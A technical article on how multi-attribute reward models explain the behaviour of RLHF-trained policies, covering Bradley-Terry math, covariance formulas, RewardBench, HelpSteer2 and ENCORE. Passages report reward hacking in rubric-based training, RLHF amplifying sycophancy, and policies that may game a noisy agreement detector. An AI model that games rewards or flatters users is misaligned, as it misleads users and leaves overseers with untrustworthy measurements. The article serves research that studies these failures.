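# Multi-Attribute and Decomposable Reward Models as Explanations of Trained Behaviour

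## Reward models, attributes and what an explanation must show

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people (or AI judges standing in for them) would prefer, then use its numbers to train another language model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects much of what users notice about a chatbot, including its tone, answer length, formatting and how readily it refuses requests. When a trained policy has a stable tendency, or trait, such as writing long answers or agreeing with whatever the user believes, the reward model is an obvious place to look for the cause.

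An ordinary reward model reveals little about why a policy behaves as it does after training, because it outputs only one number per response. Multi-attribute and decomposable reward models split that number into named parts, such as correctness, verbosity or safety. These parts are meant to show which rewarded quality gave the policy which trait. Whether they do depends a good deal on what an explanation must show.

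### From comparisons to a policy

Reward models are trained on preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered with just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Labels can also come from other sources. The datasets studied in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) include one that takes its labels from Stack Exchange upvotes and another in which a language model writes the worse answer on purpose.

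The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the embedding (4,096 of them in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). A final linear layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. To fit those coefficients, developers need a rule that links scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With x for the prompt, y⁺ for the winning response and y⁻ for the losing one:

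P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In words, the wider the gap between the two scores, the surer the predicted choice. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only differences in score matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the alternatives.

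In the last step, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and the strength of this penalty relative to the reward determines how far the policy moves.

In the South African president example, GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious, and in full sentences. The record shows only that it won, which fits a reward model that learned to value correctness, but also one that learned to value length or caution. A larger dataset helps separate these qualities only if it includes answers that have some of them without the others, and often it doesn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many different reward functions explain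 the same preferences, whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can look exactly like one that matters. Even when the network distinguishes these qualities internally, the reward head adds them together into a single score before anyone sees the result.

### Splitting the number

A decomposed reward keeps the parts apart until the final sum:

r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

Each rᵢ is the response's score on one attribute and each wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Some systems fix the weights once and others choose them afresh for every prompt. An invented example with three attributes shows the arithmetic:

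| Attribute | Weight | Response A | Response B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Total reward | | 3.3 | 3.0 | +0.3 |

Response A scores 0.3 higher than response B, which gives it a 57% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column shows that A's lead on correctness outweighs its deficit on the other two attributes. If a developer raises the verbosity weight to 0.3, response B wins by 3.8 to 3.5. The weights are appealing because they appear to show what the developer rewards and to let the developer adjust it.

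What an attribute's name means, and how much evidence it needs, depends on where the name came from. In some systems, annotators rate each response on named scales before training starts, and the model learns to predict their ratings. "Correctness" then means whatever standard the annotators applied when they rated responses for correctness, which may be vague but is at least on record. In other methods, researchers search a network's internal activations for directions or features, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, and only afterwards look for a word that fits what they found. That word is a hypothesis about what the direction or feature represents, so it needs separate evidence.

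*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Decomposed Reward Models, which find directions in preference data first and label them afterwards. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, the method subtracts the losing response's embedding from the winning one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on, up to 2,048 directions for the Gemma-2B model. Each direction serves as a reward head, which scores a response by projecting its embedding onto that direction. For a new user, the method sets the weights of the heads from a handful of that user's comparisons. The procedure doesn't give the directions meanings or show which end of each is the good one, since the sign of a principal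 component is arbitrary and one has to consider both. The researchers label heads at the end, by running the top 100 on test sets for particular attributes and noting which does best on each. With Gemma-2B, head 9 ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for a conventional single head.

Head 9, "the humour head", also tied for first place on user-friendliness, and head 12 came first on both storytelling and linguistic creativity, so heads and attributes don't match one to one. Some of the test categories may hold only 80-odd pairs, and the best of 100 heads on a set that small will look better than it is. The comparison with random heads is more informative. When Luo and colleagues fitted the weights on five comparisons per attribute with Gemma-2B, 100 principal-component heads averaged 90.0%, the better of two sets of random heads averaged 84.8%, and the single head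 averaged 71.4%. Most of the gain over the single head seems to come from having many heads to reweight, whatever their directions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the principal components account for more of the gain (93.1%, against 87.5% for random heads and 84.4% for the single head). The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the heads by hand.

### Three kinds of faithfulness

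If someone explains a high reward by saying the response was correct, that explanation can be true in one sense and false in another, so it helps to distinguish these senses.

An explanation is faithful to the score if its named parts, combined as stated, reproduce the reward model's scores. This test can be very easy to pass. A linear reward head can be rewritten in terms of any complete set of perpendicular directions, even random ones, and the parts will still add up to exactly the original score. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the names are accurate.

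An explanation is faithful to the cause if changing a named part changes the score in the way the explanation implies. To check this, someone edits the response, an activation inside the model or a weight, and then scores the response again. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this for length, using school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, padded or not. None of the five reward models tested did. An older one favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against wordiness, did the opposite and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Attributing these models' scores to correctness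 alone would therefore leave out the effect of length.

Last, an explanation is faithful to the policy if the named parts and weights predict what the trained policy does. This test matters most for explaining traits, and it is the hardest to run. During on-policy training, the policy is rewarded for new responses it generates, which may differ greatly from those in the preference data. Training will favour any feature of these responses that raises the total reward, including features nobody has named. The only direct check is to train a policy and measure its behaviour.

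### A length bias inside "helpfulness"

Singhal and colleagues provide an example of how far the score and the policy's behaviour can diverge. One of their reward models learned from WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open questions, which researchers commonly use as "helpfulness" data. This reward model could be described as a decomposed reward with a single part, called helpfulness, with a weight of 1. The description matches the score exactly because it only renames it. It would lead us to expect that training will make the policy's answers more helpful.

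Training mostly made the responses longer, from an average of 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. To see how much else had changed, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how far the reward had risen within each bin. The reward rose by 0.82 points overall, but by only 0.02 points, or about 2% of the total, among responses of similar length. The 2% figure is unreliable because few responses from before and after training fell into the same bins, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model. On the other two datasets it was 27% and 53%. The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length of 156 tokens. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58%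 for the policy trained on the learned reward.

A longer answer may carry more information, and the simulated judges may also favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues concede. Still, someone who knew only "helpfulness, weight 1" would not have predicted that the answers would more than double in length. Other qualities can be hidden in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also deals with paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words copied from the question.

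One possible remedy is to make length a separate term with its own weight, roughly as Lamparth and colleagues did. They took the score of a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, subtracted a penalty λ for every 100 tokens, and trained a small Llama model on the result with λ at 0, 4 and 8, four runs each. The formula gives both terms exactly, so it is faithful to the score, and changing λ changes the reward as the formula implies. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed with λ at 0, so the penalty was responsible, but nobody could have inferred the overconfidence from the two terms and their weights.

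The weights in a reward model sometimes indicate how training will change a policy's behaviour. In rubric-based training, a language-model judge scores each response on a list of written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the reward weight in the rubrics it covers fell on criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Over training, the policy's success on those criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria that penalise errors and other faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, but someone who had looked at the weights beforehand could have guessed that responses would grow longer, though perhaps not that they would contain more errors.

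### What RewardBench measures

Developers usually judge reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. The first widely used one was *RewardBench* (Nathan Lambert and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,985 prompts in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and a reward model is correct when it scores the chosen response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In the first five, the reward model must give its top score to the one right response among four, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should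 outscore every wrong one, by a margin wider than the spread among the right answers.

Accuracy of this kind is useful, but it tests none of the three kinds of faithfulness. It depends only on the total score, so swapping the labels "correctness" and "verbosity" inside a decomposed reward model would not change it. *Probing Preference Representations* similarly notes that ranking tests typically give no information on separate dimensions of preference, and offers six probing tasks that do. The benchmarks also lack the controlled edits to responses that would isolate a cause. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the RewardBench 2 table at publication, 84.1%, and it is one of the five reward models in which Fein and colleagues found a length bias.

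Malik and colleagues checked how well their benchmark predicts downstream results. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. When they trained policies on 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they had a different starting point from the policy. For instance, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored a policy that started from Tulu 3, a separate offshoot of the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient". Evan Frick and colleagues had already found, in *How to Evaluate Reward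 Models for RLHF* (2024), that among top models a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF.

Those checks concern a policy's general quality, and predicting a particular trait requires more. When a developer removes one bias from a reward model, the repair may work, shift the pressure onto another bias, or overshoot and make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three outcomes can produce identical results on any fixed set of test responses, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward of every response in the set. To tell the outcomes apart, an evaluator has to look at what the policy writes after training.

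## What attribute weights predict about a trained policy

One can use algebra to calculate the outcome of an idealised version of training from the reward and the starting model, without training a policy and reading what it writes. The calculation shows how much someone could infer from a table of attribute weights, and what else they would need to know.

For each prompt x, RLHF usually aims for the policy π that maximises

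E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it, as the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π writes. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β lets the reward dominate. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

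π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves without calculus that the resulting policy, π*, is optimal. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) for any policy π. The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies coincide, so only π* maximizes the objective. Dymetman adds that control theorists had the result in the 2000s and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

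The two invented responses from the earlier table, A and B, scored 3.3 and 3.0. If the reference policy produced only these two, each half the time, the optimal policy would produce A 57% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 0.1.

### How fast an attribute rises

Now let the reward be a weighted sum, r = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, and take any attribute j. Its average under the optimal policy is

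E[r_j] = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · r_j · exp(r/β) / Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β)

As training pushes harder on the reward, 1/β grows. Differentiating this fraction with respect to 1/β, using the quotient rule, leaves the average of r_j · r minus the product of their separate averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

d E[r_j] / d(1/β) = Cov(r_j, r) = Σᵢ wᵢ Cov(r_j, rᵢ)

The covariance runs over the policy's own responses to a single prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the formula for any bounded measure of behaviour, in order to explain why models often agree more with users' false beliefs after RLHF. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

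Attribute j's own weight appears in only one term of the sum, w_j times the variance of r_j, and the other terms come from the other attributes. An attribute with a weight of zero will therefore still rise if it covaries positively with a rewarded one, and an attribute with a positive weight can fall if it tends to be low where more heavily weighted ones are high. A small increase in wᵢ changes the average of r_j at the rate Cov(rᵢ, r_j)/β. Since covariance is symmetric, a little extra weight on helpfulness raises verbosity by as much as the same extra weight on verbosity would raise helpfulness.

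The covariance is taken within a prompt because training doesn't change which questions the policy gets. Suppose hard questions draw long answers, and the reward model scores answers to hard questions lower. Length and reward would then be negatively correlated across the whole dataset, but this wouldn't affect the policy. The policy is affected by whether longer answers to the same question score higher, and they may well do so even when the pooled correlation is negative. A developer who estimates correlations between attributes from pooled data could get even the direction wrong.

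Nothing in the derivation requires r_j to be part of the reward. It could be the number of exclamation marks, or a trait that the policy either shows or doesn't show in a given response. For a yes-or-no trait that appears in a share p of the responses, the covariance becomes

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If the gap is one point and the trait appears in half the responses, its share initially rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of 1/β. If the trait appears in 1% of responses, the rate is about 0.01. A trait that the reference policy almost never shows therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it scores well.

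Shapira and colleagues measured this gap for sycophancy. They took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief, had a model write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which obeys a similar covariance formula with the reward's rank in place of its value, to responses from a different model. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Selecting on a reward should move behaviour in the direction the reward favours, but here the gap measured on one model's instructed responses also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses. The experiment did not test whether the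 gap predicts the size of the change.

### Helpfulness, verbosity and a penalty

An example with two attributes shows how far a reading of the weights can mislead. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, helpfulness and verbosity scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.6. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a weighted sum gives another Gaussian with the same covariances and a shifted mean. Writing w_h and w_v for the two weights and ρ for the correlation, the shifts are

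helpfulness: (w_h + ρ · w_v) / β

verbosity: (ρ · w_h + w_v) / β

With β at 1, they come out as follows:

| Weights (helpfulness, verbosity) | Correlation in the policy's responses | Change in helpfulness | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.6 | +0.64 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | +1.00 | +0.80 |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.8 | +0.52 | +0.20 |

In the first row, training raises verbosity by 0.6 standard deviations even though the reward gives it no weight. In the second row, the reward penalizes verbosity, but verbosity doesn't change because the penalty only cancels the increase that comes from rewarding helpfulness. ArmoRM, a reward model with nineteen attributes, makes this kind of correction.

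The penalty seems to reduce helpfulness a good deal, but part of that reduction comes from a smaller move away from the reference policy. The KL divergence is 0.5 with the first weights and 0.32 with the second. A developer willing to accept a divergence of 0.5 with the second weights could lower β to 0.8, which would give a helpfulness gain of 0.8 and still leave verbosity at zero. At equal divergence, the penalty therefore reduces the gain in helpfulness by a fifth.

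The last row is worrying because the policy becomes more verbose despite an explicit penalty on verbosity. This happens when a developer estimates the correlation at 0.6 from a preference dataset and sets the penalty to −0.6, but the correlation in the policy's own responses is 0.8. The second and fourth rows have identical weights, so one cannot distinguish their outcomes from the reward formula alone.

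### Percentage shares of a score

Explanations of a decomposed reward often give the percentage of the score that came from each part, such as correctness or safety. If a response gets 4 points from one part and 6 from another, the split is 40/60. Subtracting 5 from the second part for every response to that prompt leaves this response with 4 and 1, a split of 80/20. Subtracting 7 instead makes the first part 133% of the total and the second −33%.

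Rankings and Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in score, so they don't change. The optimal policy doesn't change either, because the factor exp(−5/β) multiplies every response and Z(x) absorbs it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training on preferences without a separate reward model, states both facts as lemmas. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) defines two rewards as equivalent whenever they differ by a function of the prompt alone. Preference data can't distinguish between equivalent rewards, so a percentage that varies among them describes a convention. Human ratings have the same problem, since a scale that runs from 0 to 4 could just as well run from 1 to 5, and every share would change.

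Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the arbitrary constant. If a second response has parts of 3 and 2, the first response leads by 1 point on the first part and 4 on the second, a split of 20/80. Subtracting 5 from the second part of both responses does not change that split. Even in these comparisons, points are often clearer than percentages, because in the earlier table correctness would account for 333% of response A's lead.

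A related weakness is that weights depend on the attributes' units. Multiplying an attribute by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives the same reward, so weights can be compared with each other only when their attributes vary by similar amounts among responses to a prompt. The Gaussian example avoids this problem by setting both standard deviations to 1.

Dividing a score difference among the attributes still describes only the score. If the weights were 1 for the first attribute and 0 for verbosity, this method would correctly attribute 0% of the difference to verbosity, even though training on that reward makes the policy more verbose.

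### Where real training departs from the formula

Covariances in the Gaussian example never change, which is why the shifts grow in proportion to 1/β. In general the covariance belongs to the current policy, and it moves as the policy moves. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of a trait. Every response with the trait scores 1. Most responses without it score 0, but a few score very highly. Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses have the trait, and that 1% of those without it score 5. The average reward is then higher with the trait, 1 against 0.05, and at first the trait spreads:

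| 1/β | Share of responses with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 3% |

As the pressure increases, the rare 5-point responses come to dominate and the trait nearly disappears. A prediction from average rewards would have been right for light training but badly wrong for heavy training. The penalty needed to hold the trait at its original level also falls. Shapira and colleagues derive this penalty exactly, and in this example it is 0.79 points at 1/β = 0.5, 0.09 at 1/β = 1, and zero at 1/β = 2. It also differs from prompt to prompt, so a single fixed weight can at best hold a trait steady on average.

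One way to avoid the problem of changing covariances is to compute the optimal policy's behaviour directly from samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this to study how much true reward a policy gains. It draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweights each by the exponential of its reward. A developer could use the same method to estimate how common a trait becomes, by scoring the samples for that trait and reweighting them, without training anything. However, reweighting can only redistribute probability among the sampled responses, and a policy under strong pressure may write things that the reference model would hardly ever write.

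Then there is the question of whether training reaches the optimum at all. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for this step, solves the objective only approximately, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that the tuning of the KL penalty can materially affect how the final model behaves. Incomplete training can matter even in the tidy Gaussian case. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features, together with policies of the same exponential form, which have adjustable weights θ of their own. With β at 1 and the true reward weights written as w, the gradient of the training objective is

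V(θ) · (w − θ)

where V(θ) is the within-prompt covariance matrix of the features under the current policy. So the covariances determine the route as well as the destination. With reward weights of (1, −0.6) and a correlation of 0.6, the first step goes in the direction (0.64, 0). The policy starts out by favouring helpfulness alone, which brings verbosity with it, and only later steps add the tilt against verbosity. If the steps are very small, verbosity climbs to 0.15 before it returns to zero, and at that peak helpfulness has made 0.39 of its eventual gain of 0.64. Someone who stopped training there would find a more verbose policy and might blame the penalty, although the weights were exactly right for the optimum. A real language model has billions of parameters in place of these two, so the figures illustrate the effect and don't forecast its size.

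The best-fitting reward model may also depend on which policy wrote the responses that raters compared. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this happens when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Weights fitted to one model's answers could therefore change when refitted on the trained policy's answers, even if the raters' values stayed the same.

An attribute score is only a measurement of the quality it is named after. The covariance formula also applies to the quality itself, whose change depends on its covariance with the total reward. If real helpfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with the helpfulness score, and the reward is that score alone, raising the score by one standard deviation raises real helpfulness by half a standard deviation. Qualities that no attribute covers can change in the same way, and strong optimisation can exploit them.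 Penalties have the same problem. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement will be noisy, since people often imply a stance through framing instead of stating it, and that a policy trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its systematic errors. The measured rate of agreement would then fall even though the policy kept telling users they were right.

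## Rated attributes with fixed weights: HelpSteer2 and ENCORE

The most direct way to obtain attribute scores is to ask people for them. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, a dataset it released in June 2024 as the successor to its HelpSteer dataset of 2023. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and NVIDIA's own models wrote most of the responses. The annotators gave each response a score from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

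- Helpfulness is how useful the response is, and the guidelines equate it with overall quality.
- Correctness covers factual accuracy, and also whether the response includes everything the prompt asked for.
- Coherence is clarity and consistency, without repetition.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the vocabulary of an expert.
- Verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt calls for.

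One example in the guidelines is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence giving the same answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2, compared with one in HelpSteer. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped pairs on which annotators still differed widely about helpfulness, discarding about half of all annotations in total. The extra ratings and filtering seem to have helped. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on HelpSteer, although HelpSteer2 also contained better responses.

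### From ratings to a single reward

The reward model's final linear layer outputs five numbers, one for each attribute. Wang and colleagues trained one such model from Llama 3 70B and another from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, minimising the squared error between each number and the human rating. A predicted 4 should mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are only comparable between responses to the same prompt. The researchers also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish it from quality. Their evidence is benchmark accuracy, which can't show whether padding a response would change only its verbosity score.

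The table below gives the fixed weights that combine the five predictions into one reward, as listed in the model cards for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*. The other columns describe the human ratings. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Attribute | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Standard deviation | Weight (340B) | Weight (70B) |
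|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.33 | −0.40 |

If the 70B model predicted the guideline ratings exactly, "No" would score 7.6 and the full sentence 6.7, a lead of 0.9 points. Helpfulness adds 0.65 to that lead and verbosity adds 0.80, while complexity subtracts 0.55. The verbosity penalty is the largest contributor, but the positive weight on complexity cancels most of its effect. If wordy answers also tend to use more elaborate language, the reward penalises length less than the verbosity weight alone would.

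Verbosity has a negative weight even though its correlation with helpfulness is slightly positive. This is possible because a weight measures the effect of changing one score while the others stay the same. If two responses have the same scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, the reward model gives a higher reward to the less verbose one.

Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect what separates the chosen from the rejected responses in that benchmark, rather than anyone's opinion about how much each quality matters.

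### Helpfulness and correctness as near-duplicates

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness makes their separate weights hard to interpret. Given the standard deviations in the table, the gap between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. Swapping the 70B model's weights, so that helpfulness gets 0.80 and correctness 0.65, would typically change a score by 0.06 points, while the weighted sum of the two ratings varies by about 1.8 points. Scores based on correctness alone would have a correlation of 0.99 with the original weighted sum.

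Many pairs of weights would therefore rank the rated responses almost identically, so the ratings give a search or regression little basis for choosing among them. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.94 between two predictors makes the standard error of each weight about three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. This may explain a difference between the two model cards. The 340B and 70B models learned from the same ratings, and four of their five weights are fairly close, but the weight on helpfulness is 0.30 for the 340B model and 0.65 for the 70B model. The two models' predictions may also differ in spread, which would affect the best weights. The lower weight is therefore weak evidence that helpfulness counts half as much in the larger model's overall score.

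Part of the correlation is surely real, since a wrong answer is rarely useful. Wang and colleagues note that it rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer, and suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, helpfulness depends on factual accuracy. But the guidelines also make the two attributes overlap. An answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for loses points on correctness for being incomplete and on helpfulness for missing the goal. The same annotators gave both ratings, so a good or bad impression of a response could affect both. The correlation between the two attributes is higher than the agreement between annotators on either of them. These statistics aren't strictly comparable, but annotators seem to have made nearly the same judgement for both attributes.

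HelpSteer2 therefore provides very little support for the claim that a response won because it was correct and not because it was helpful. The weights on correctness and helpfulness are mostly meaningful only as a sum. How that sum is split could start to matter during on-policy training if the policy found responses that score high on one attribute and low on the other. Such responses are rare in HelpSteer2, so the reward model's separate predictions for them would be based on few examples.

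### Policies trained on a different sum

Wang and colleagues went on to train policies, but they left complexity and verbosity out of the reward. It was

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They used this sum for PPO and for an iterative version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes ten responses to each prompt and learns from the best and the worst. Average response length fell slightly, from 1,514 characters to 1,497 with PPO and from 1,532 to 1,492 with iterative DPO. Neither policy received the verbosity penalty listed in the model card (a weight of −0.4), so it can't explain the drop, though someone who had read only the card might think it did. The changes are also small enough to be noise.

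Correctness had the largest weight, yet PPO lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.603 to 0.563. The researchers suspect that the policy drifted on multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2 contains too few of them. This version of TruthfulQA measures the probability a model assigns to true options in a list, so the answers the policy writes itself may have become more accurate even though the score fell. The natural way to check would be to score the trained policies on each of the five attributes, but the researchers didn't report those scores.

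An earlier run is more informative about correlated attributes. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with DPO directly on the human ratings, treating the response rated more helpful as the winner and ignoring the other four attributes. The TruthfulQA score rose from 0.603 to 0.632. They attribute the gain to the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness, since choosing the more helpful response nearly always meant choosing the more correct one. If they are right, correctness improved without a weight of its own, as the covariance formula allows.

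### Weighting safety rules by entropy

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise searching for weights on a benchmark because it leaks information about the test into the model. They instead calculate the weights from the ratings alone. Their method applies to safety rules, such as "The response should not stereotype based on race, gender, or sexual orientation." With GPT-4's help, they picked 10 rules from a pool of 100. Llama3-70B-Instruct then rated both responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on every rule, from 0 to 1, and they trained a reward model with one output per rule to predict these ratings.

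The weights depend on the entropy of each rule's ratings. If p(s) is the share of responses that receive score s, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Entropy is zero when every response gets the same score and highest when all the scores are equally common. Rule k then gets the weight

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−H_j / τ), with τ = 2

Suppose there are only two rules. One spreads its ratings evenly over five scores, and the other gives 90% of responses the same score and divides the rest evenly among the other four. Their entropies are 1.61 and 0.46, so their weights are 0.36 and 0.64.

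This scheme relies on a pattern in which rules with higher entropy are less accurate. Li and colleagues measured each rule's accuracy as how often the response rated higher on that rule was the one people had preferred. Across the 10 rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one safety dataset, −0.96 on another, and −0.93 on the two combined. An extended version of the paper, *ENCORE* (2025), also reports −0.94 with a smaller judge and −0.89 with 20 rules. The pattern looks reliable for ratings by Llama models on these safety data, but a correlation across 10 or 20 rules is weak evidence about other attributes or about human raters.

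Li and colleagues also argue that ordinary training would push the weights of high-entropy rules towards zero. Write dₖ for how much higher rule k rates the winning response than the losing one, and m for the winner's lead in total reward. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the rule's weight, summed over comparisons, is

∂L/∂w_k = −Σ σ(−m) · dₖ

If all the weights start at zero, m is zero, σ(−m) is ½ everywhere, and the first step is proportional to the average of dₖ. If a rule rates winners and losers about the same on average, its average dₖ is near zero, so its weight hardly moves. The weight stays small afterwards as long as the rule's ratings are unrelated to the mistakes the other rules leave uncorrected.

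The argument holds for rules that carry no information about preferences, but a rule can have high entropy and still be informative. The theorem defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher, so it assumes the connection between entropy and accuracy that it is supposed to explain. A rule that gave every winner 1 and every loser 0 would have the highest entropy possible on a two-point scale, along with perfect accuracy and a large gradient. A rule that gave every response 0.8 would have zero entropy and zero gradient, yet ENCORE would assign it the largest weight. The extended version acknowledges that constant ratings would have very low entropy, but considers them unlikely from a capable judge. The large weight on a constant rule would be meaningless, though it would do little harm because the rule adds the same amount to every response's score.

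On the safety tasks of RewardBench, the reward model reached these accuracies with different weights:

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based (ENCORE) | 88.5% | 83.1% |
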